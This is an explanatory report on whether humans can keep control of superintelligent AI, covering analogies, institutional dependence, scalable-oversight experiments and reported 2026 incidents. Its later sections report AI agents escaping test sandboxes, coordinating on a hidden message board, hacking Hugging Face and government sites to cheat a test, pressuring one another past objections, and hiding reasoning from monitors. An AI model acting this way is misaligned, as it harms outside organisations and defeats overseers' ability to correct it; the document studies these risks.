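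In another comparison, Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being a newly built AI that is loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and it answers one question a week. The AI has to make most of the judgements itself, so the fern has little control even if the AI is completely loyal. But people, unlike a fern, can often judge a result that they could not have produced. For example, a patient can tell whether a drug has stopped the pain without knowing any chemistry.

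Aguirre sees one way people might control a superintelligence, which is to build it from formally verified parts, with great care and gradual increases in capability. He says this would take "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices".

### Voters, boards and courts

Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports the economist Glen Weyl's view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. Bowkis uses the same idea to answer Hinton. Voters can dismiss a government that designs fighter jets and runs a central bank, even though no voter could do either. If states and large companies count as more intelligent than any individual, then people already control something more intelligent than themselves, though imperfectly.

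But Bowkis adds that people have restrained these bodies only by getting an equally powerful body to act against them, as when states impose sanctions on other states or the European Union makes laws for social media companies. A court can restrain a technology company when a citizen with a complaint cannot, because the rest of the state backs the court. The equivalent for AI would be another system of similar ability that people could rely on, and Bowkis suggests setting AI systems against one another.

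States and companies also consist of people. Carlsmith points out that human abilities limit corporations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a corporation without humans. Employees can leak documents, and soldiers can refuse to fire. A superintelligence might contain no people. *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes one that would surpass entire firms and societies as well as individuals, so courts would be weaker than it, just as citizens would.

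### Inspecting, copying and retraining

In their essay "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Pope use the comparison with people as a reason for optimism. According to Bowkis's summary, they argue that societies already teach people values remarkably well, and that access to a neural network's weights should allow much more powerful methods.

Developers have tools that no parent, employer or government has. A developer can repeatedly restore an AI to exactly the same state, change one detail and see what the AI does differently. To test a job candidate this way, an employer would have to wipe the candidate's memory after each interview. Developers also choose what the AI learns from and which behaviour to reward, and they can apply a correction to every copy they run.

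The chimpanzees and the slow executive have none of these big advantages. But a developer can retrain away a fault only after someone notices it, and until then every copy has it. Bowkis also objects that a small failure rate could be disastrous in a very capable system. He notes that most people learn their society's values, but some politicians still take bribes.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether a very capable AI would also be powerful, which most of the arguments that humans couldn't control one take for granted. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They define capability as what a system can do, and power as its ability to change the world around it. They argue that humans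 became powerful more through tools and technology than through raw intelligence, and that an AI would likewise need access to money, machines or people before its ability had much effect. People can withhold that access. For example, a company can give an AI only the permissions its task requires and set up automatic cut-offs in case it misbehaves.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, supports the distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He jokes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* raises the related objection that people already own software far better than they are at particular tasks, and it does not generally disempower them.

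One good reply is that gaining and holding power takes skills of its own, such as planning, persuasion and coordination. *Precedents for the unprecedented* argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at these too, and the usual definition of superintelligence supports this, since it covers nearly all intellectual work. A route planner can only plan routes, so it does not disempower its owner. Another good reply, from a reader responding to Patel, is that humans on the savannah are weak alone and strong in large groups, but a single AI is already a group because it can copy itself and share what it learns.

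The other reply is that people may hand over the access themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents work best in order to beat their rivals, and that some agents will become so embedded in power grids and financial systems that nobody can easily switch them off. He also argues that this competition will produce selfish agents, which is more doubtful, because developers shape an AI's behaviour far more directly through training than buyers do by choosing among finished products. However, people could come to depend on AI agents in the way he describes even if the agents were not selfish.

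Narayanan and Kapoor's essay looks ahead to AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but not to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. Asked what comes after the world they describe, they answer, "We do not know." They have since put more weight on institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They call institutions an important source of stability, and say institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

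### When institutions stop needing people

Whether institutions can keep AI in check depends partly on why they answer to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that they do so because they need people, as well as because of votes and laws. Governments need people to pay taxes, work and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people bargaining power. The paper cites Charles Tilly's history of European states, in which rulers who needed money and soldiers for their wars had to make concessions to the people who supplied them.

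AI could remove that need without rebelling or breaking any law. The cause, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, would be "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". Each replacement could be sensible on its own. For example, a ministry might replace its tax inspectors because AI finds more fraud, and an army might replace its drivers to save their lives. The changes then reinforce one another, since companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing laws, and a state that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to refuse them.

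Oil states are a partial test of how governments treat citizens they don't depend on for income. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares a future AI economy to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper says that most of those citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends much of its oil money on public jobs and services, and citizens are fairly prosperous but have little power over their rulers. An AI economy might likewise leave people comfortable but without control.

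Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive when a government gets a large income from something other than its people's work. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders, and AI could remove that need too.

Another objection is that losing power is not always a disaster. Many aristocrats went on living well after they lost influence during the industrial revolution. This is a fair point about welfare, but even if humans lived well under a superintelligence, they would still have lost control.

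*Gradual Disempowerment* is a forecast, and no society has yet run without human labour. But if it is right, it is a problem for claim (c) as well as for Kapoor and colleagues, because a government that no longer needs its people has less reason to regulate AI on their behalf. *Position* therefore recommends passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to do so.

### A superintelligence with its own control problem

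In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asks whether a superintelligence would want to become more powerful. If weaker beings cannot control stronger ones, an AI that builds a stronger successor risks losing everything to it. Gans applies this argument to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

His model is a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People have strengths between 0 and 1. The AI starts at 0 and spends resources to become stronger for as long as the next step brings in more than it uses up. For example, if people own 10 units of resources, spread evenly across the strengths, reaching strength y brings in 10y. If getting there uses up 3y², each step is worth taking, and the AI ends up with everything except the 3 units it spent. If it uses up 8y², the AI stops at y = 0.625, and the strongest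 37.5% of people keep what they have.

Gans then adds two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI faces the same control problem as its makers. If it switched on an AI that specialized in accumulating power, that AI would be stronger and have different aims, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources and no paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI therefore never switches on such an AI. It does switch on AIs that research better ways of making paperclips, because they cannot take anything from it. It gets its materials by trade, and people are no worse off.

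Gans names two ways this could fail. An AI might be better than people at giving a successor the right goals, although he sees no clear reason to expect that. Or it might improve itself directly and keep its aims, without creating a separate AI, and the danger would return. His jungle also has no coalitions, which are how weaker parties usually restrain stronger ones.

A more practical difficulty is that the AI in the model decides whether to build a successor, while at present developers decide and use AI to help. An AI that wanted to prevent a stronger successor would have to refuse or sabotage that work, so people would already have lost some control over it. Even if the AI chose not to build a successor, a government or company could still build a power-seeking AI itself.

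### What decides who keeps control

Four other features affect these outcomes at least as much as the difference in intelligence does: whether the weaker party can keep up, whether it can see what the stronger party is doing, whether the stronger party depends on it, and whether rivals restrain the stronger party.

| Weaker and stronger party | Can the weaker keep up? | Does the stronger depend on it? | Can it see what is going on? | Do rivals restrain the stronger? | Who has control? |
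|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and humans | No | No | No | Rarely | Humans |
| Slow executive and company | No | Only formally | Only through the company's reports | Not in Aguirre's story | Mostly the company |
| Voters and a democratic state | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes: courts, parties, other states | Shared |
| Citizens and an undemocratic oil state | Mostly | Much less | Partly | Few at home | Mostly the rulers |

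The oil state is the most useful comparison because its rulers are no more intelligent than its citizens. It shows that people can lose control to those who are no more capable than they are, if those in power stop needing them. The slow executive loses control mainly because his company works faster than he does, though nobody there means him harm.

Developers can still influence three of these features. They can make an AI wait for approval, record what it does and have independently built systems check it, though each takes time or money. Dependence is harder to preserve, because replacing human work is much of the reason for building AI.

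Having several AI systems helps only if they are rivals and at least one reliably answers to people. Systems trained by similar methods on similar data may share a fault and fail to report it in one another. Competition between owners can also make matters worse, because each has a reason to give its system more speed and access than the others have.

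## Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger systems

A weaker party has little chance of keeping control if it cannot tell good work from bad. Researchers can measure this ability by having a person or a weaker AI model judge a stronger model's answers, then counting how often the verdict is right. They call the subject scalable oversight because they want supervision that keeps working as the supervised systems improve.

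Developers need such verdicts both to decide whether to accept a piece of work and to train models by rewarding what the judge approves. Mistakes do more damage in training, because the model learns to repeat what the judge wrongly approved.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. Computer scientists study this difference in interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a prover of unlimited ability and decides whether to accept its claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the idea to a person questioning an AI.

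One example is Freivalds' test, which checks the multiplication of two matrices (grids of numbers) without redoing it. The verifier multiplies the claimed answer by a random column of zeros and ones. She then multiplies the second original matrix by the same column, multiplies the first matrix by the result, and checks whether the two final columns match. A wrong answer has at most a 1/2 chance of passing. Repeating the test five times with fresh random columns reduces that chance to at most 1/32, or about 3%, no matter how capable the answer's author is.

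The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of a weak checker certifying work it could not have done. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. He released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to read it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

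A program that checks formal proofs applies fixed rules to each step and cannot find proofs itself. It would reject a false step whether a superintelligence or a student wrote it. For a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people would still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, but that statement is short. So a large capability gap does not by itself prevent oversight.

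Most real decisions, such as whether a merger is wise or a curriculum is good, lack such a checker because nobody can write down exactly what would count as a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees exclude contested judgements, creative work, questions whose evidence is unavailable, and questions about how a program behaves on every input. The last exclusion matters most here because it covers whether a system will ever harm anyone, which Rice's theorem shows no general checker can decide.

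Even when a claim has a clear answer, verifying it can take more checks than a person has time for. Zhang and colleagues imagine an organiser checking an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, and a bad one may break only one of them, so a random check may have only a 1% chance of finding the fault. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, more than 300 checks must pass before the risk of accepting a bad schedule falls to 5%. An organiser with time for 20 checks cannot reduce the risk that far, and every extra check adds another chance of rejecting a good schedule by mistake. Freivalds' test works well because each check has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the answer.

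### Debate and the single adviser

Where no exact checker exists, researchers have tried to use the stronger system's ability to expose its own mistakes. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. The method relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an answer the researchers have chosen. That answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believed the model would score 50%.

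The early experiments used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person advised them. Dishonest human advisers deceived them 40% of the time. Judges were right 78% of the time with AI debaters and 80% with an AI adviser, partly because the models available then argued badly.

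AI debate gave better results a few months later. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that human judges chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% with a debate. For AI judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keep the most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. A superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive, so the result favours debate over a single adviser.

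But these debaters were not much more intelligent than their judges. They knew more only because they had read the story. The judges also had a tool that showed exactly which quotations came from the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when they tested weak judges in 2024 on tasks where the judge could see all the material.

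### Human judges

More recent work has tested people on questions about which they already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, and had them judge factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 AI debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. The single adviser did the most harm when it argued for a falsehood to someone who had started with the right answer. The person abandoned that answer in about half of those 140 sessions.

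*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used stronger debaters and less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The study collected 507 human judgements across five set-ups. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still not much better than a coin toss. Pooling the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3%. Keeping only the most confident verdicts gave 75%, but this meant discarding nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

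In all these experiments the single adviser is wrong half the time. A good model, however, is usually right, so its overseers may stop looking for mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and chose questions it answered correctly 75% of the time. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, which meant that few participants already knew the answers.

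In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model, but would have scored 75% by accepting everything it said. Arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong, but did not raise their overall score. Their 29% error rate after questioning the model is about three times the human error rate at which the more confident robot in the off-switch game stops deferring to people.

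In the second study, 106 people worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. Some also got a list of points to look up, which the model had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants took every detail they could confirm as support for the model's conclusion.

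Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also scored 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants who had seen one. The group was small, but the result suggests that a good judge should research a question before reading the model's answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model longer did worse. The successful participants probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not.

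Feedback can correct misplaced trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation followed a consistently correct adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded participants 48% of the time. People overseeing a superintelligence would soon get feedback on its weather forecasts, but they might wait decades to learn whether its plan for an economy was good.

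### AI judges

People cannot read everything a fast AI produces, so weaker AI models already do some of the judging, with mixed results. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the judging accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This supports the idea that AI systems check one another better when they are different models.

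Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the mixed record. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model produced a solution and criticised it, and the weaker model judged whether it was right. The criticism improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two pairs where it failed, the judges reported what the critic had said and did much less checking themselves. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If they are right, a weak judge depends on a second strong system that will point out the first one's errors.

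The weakest judges may need advisers who cooperate rather than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreements step by step and presented what they had agreed on. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did about 3% worse for stronger ones. The risk is that both advisers share an error, leaving nobody to object to it.

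A judge that works well on one set of questions can fail on a harder set. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then accept or reject its answers. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged, and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same judge accepted 25% of Sonnet's correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was correct.

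Training tests an AI judge harder, because the model has thousands of chances to find answers that the judge wrongly rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its only judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge scored it, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3%.

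This is encouraging, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won nearly every case by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which stopped it from explaining complicated errors properly. They think players will probably exploit a judge this way unless designers restrict them.

### How the odds change with the gap

Most of these experiments test only a few pairings of judge and model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ask how the odds change as the gap widens. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and rate both with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is d points higher than its opponent's, its chance of winning is:

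p = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A 100-point lead raises the chance of winning to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%, which leaves the weaker player with about a 9% chance.

Each model has a general rating of its overall ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In each oversight game, the model also has one rating as the overseer and another as the system being overseen.

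Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game changes in three stages as general ability increases. Below some minimum, more ability makes no difference. A slightly brighter toddler, for example, still loses every game of chess. Above the minimum, skill rises linearly with ability until the player cannot improve, which is why two superintelligences would always draw at tic-tac-toe. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy showed roughly this pattern. Oversight is easier when the opponent reaches that ceiling at a low level of general ability. Checking a Lean proof is the extreme case, because an opponent cannot make a false step valid, however intelligent it is.

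In the middle stage, the slopes of the two lines matter most. If 100 points of general ability add 80 points to a model's skill as overseer but only 20 to its skill as the system being overseen, oversight gets easier as both models gain general ability equally. If the numbers are reversed, it gets harder.

Engels and colleagues fitted these lines for four games and used them to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 general points above it:

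| Game | What the overseer must judge | Which side gains more from general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Which player in a group is secretly working against the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Whether a program contains a hidden function | System under oversight | 10.0% |
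| Wargames | Which precautions a simulated AI company should take | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate of the four games, but that rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, which amounts to almost no oversight. Random play almost never wins the other three games, and the overseers in them fail about nine times in ten.

Encouragingly, more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge, while more capable judges did better. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers, since the questions did not get harder.

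### Crossing the gap in steps

Overseeing a much stronger system might work better in steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are each safer, but there are more of them that could fail. The numbers below are an illustration calculated with the Elo formula, not results from the paper. The total gap is 400 points, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and its opponent. In the middle columns, the overseer's role has a 400-point advantage, so an overseer as able as its opponent would win 91% of the time.

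| Steps | Gap at each step | Each step, with the advantage | All steps, with the advantage | Each step, no advantage | All steps, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

With the advantage, the overseer's odds are better with two steps than with one or four. With two steps, the overseer leads by 400 − 200 = 200 points at each step, which gives it a 76% chance of succeeding at each and about a 58% chance (0.76 × 0.76) of succeeding at both. Without the advantage, every extra step lowers the odds.

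The overseer's advantage matters much more than the number of steps. With an 800-point advantage, two steps would succeed 94% of the time. Developers using nested oversight should therefore look first for tasks that favour the overseer, such as proof checking.

Engels and colleagues also consider the case where developers must repeat the whole process, for instance with each new generation of models, and any failure is permanent. If each round has a 90% chance of success, the chance that every round succeeds falls below half after seven rounds. For comparison, they cite an American safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

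The exact figures are doubtful because the models were playing roles that the researchers had given them, and a chain of real systems might not behave like a series of separate games. A trusted model with a hidden fault could pass it on to every model after it, making the true odds worse than the multiplied figure. Debate also depends on the debaters really opposing each other.

The success rates at a gap of 400 points are the most uncertain, because they come from extrapolation. The 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The rates at 400 come from extending the fitted lines beyond that range and assuming that they stay straight. None of the models was superintelligent, and nobody knows how many points would separate a superintelligence from its human overseers. Chatbot Arena might not be able to measure that gap, because its ratings depend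 on people being able to tell which answer is better.

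## What incidents with present AI systems show

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. At OpenAI, it took weeks for anyone in charge to understand what was happening. Nobody had asked these agents to misbehave, so the incidents are more realistic than staged oversight experiments, in which somebody judges every answer. They are also harder to interpret, because most of the details come from the companies.

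### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to pass a test. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

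The trouble began earlier, in training, when an agent left a note in a shared internal system on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually began using the system as a message board to share discoveries, including ways to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the shared system and it failed. The security team removed the access it knew about, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume. By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

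OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the following days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on July 19 prompted an investigation, which linked the agents to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21, about seven weeks after its staff had seen the first signs.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software. Later, on July 30, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found intrusions into accounts at four other services.

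The agents did all this to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they kept breaking into Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so continuing did not raise their scores.

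Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Another hesitated over running unauthorised code, then ran it when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The second case is a warning for plans that rely on AI systems to restrain one another, because it shows that agents can also push each other past their objections.

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It built more isolated test environments. It also now requires automated monitors to read its stronger models' step-by-step reasoning whenever those models use tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false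 alarm.

### US government websites

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also visited US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the company found no use of SEC passwords, no access to private information and no changes to SEC systems.

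The harm was therefore slight. But the agents gained access over the summer, and OpenAI discovered this only weeks or months later, while reviewing what they had done online (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*). Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

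Transluce, an outside research group, found more incidents by searching data on the open web. Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, though it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was studying the findings and notifying organisations that its agents might have affected.

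### Anthropic's incidents

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards. A White House accord followed in September.

Outside testers saw similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during security tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts alone don't establish that Mythos 5 is more dangerous, because they also depend on how many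 tests each model took and how hard the tests were.

The companies drew different conclusions. OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of its potential for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Models that employees think are too dangerous to release

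By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24), based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

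The sources said that models learn to cheat when cheating earns a reward, and get better at it as they become more capable. They also said that the most advanced models have begun to hide their reasoning, or to write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This applies to its own practice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic staff made heavy use of an unreleased model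 for coding and generating data. The model behind most of the Hugging Face incident was never meant for the public either.

Anonymous accounts like these are weaker evidence than a published test, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the sources include people who work with models that almost no outsider has seen, and OpenAI's own July account describes agents that got past its controls.

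### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

If models improve faster, developers have less time to study each one before the next arrives. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside estimate of how fast models are improving. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

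METR had unusually good access. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. However, they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

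Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, so progress that used to take a year might now take four to eleven months. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to help from AI. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower.

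Readers cannot judge most of the evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a faster race would leave less time for safety, but Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public and also had a financial reason to withhold the information. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

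An earlier document shows how much can depend on what a company leaves out of a public report. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

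The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects that pace and AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

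In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

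Figures from METR and OpenAI both suggest that AI now does a substantial part of the work of building AI, though people still do much of it. METR measured how fast models improve, while OpenAI measured how much of the work agents can finish, so neither set of figures can exactly confirm the other. OpenAI's figures also show that agents already help monitor the training of other models and get about a fifth of those tasks wrong.

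### Is control slipping?

The argument that humans are already losing control of AI rests mostly on the Hugging Face incident. The agents were far from superintelligent. They got in one another's way, misjudged the grader and left a lot of incriminating evidence on a message board. They still got past OpenAI's limits, and did so again as soon as OpenAI had repaired the system. In Fortune (2026), one insider said that researchers have no reliable way to align such models, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

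But limits are only one level of control. Another is a veto, and in July the veto worked. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests, locked away the model and paused training. The agents had been trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's account describes no attempt to prevent a shutdown. The failure came earlier, when nobody noticed soon enough that a veto was needed.

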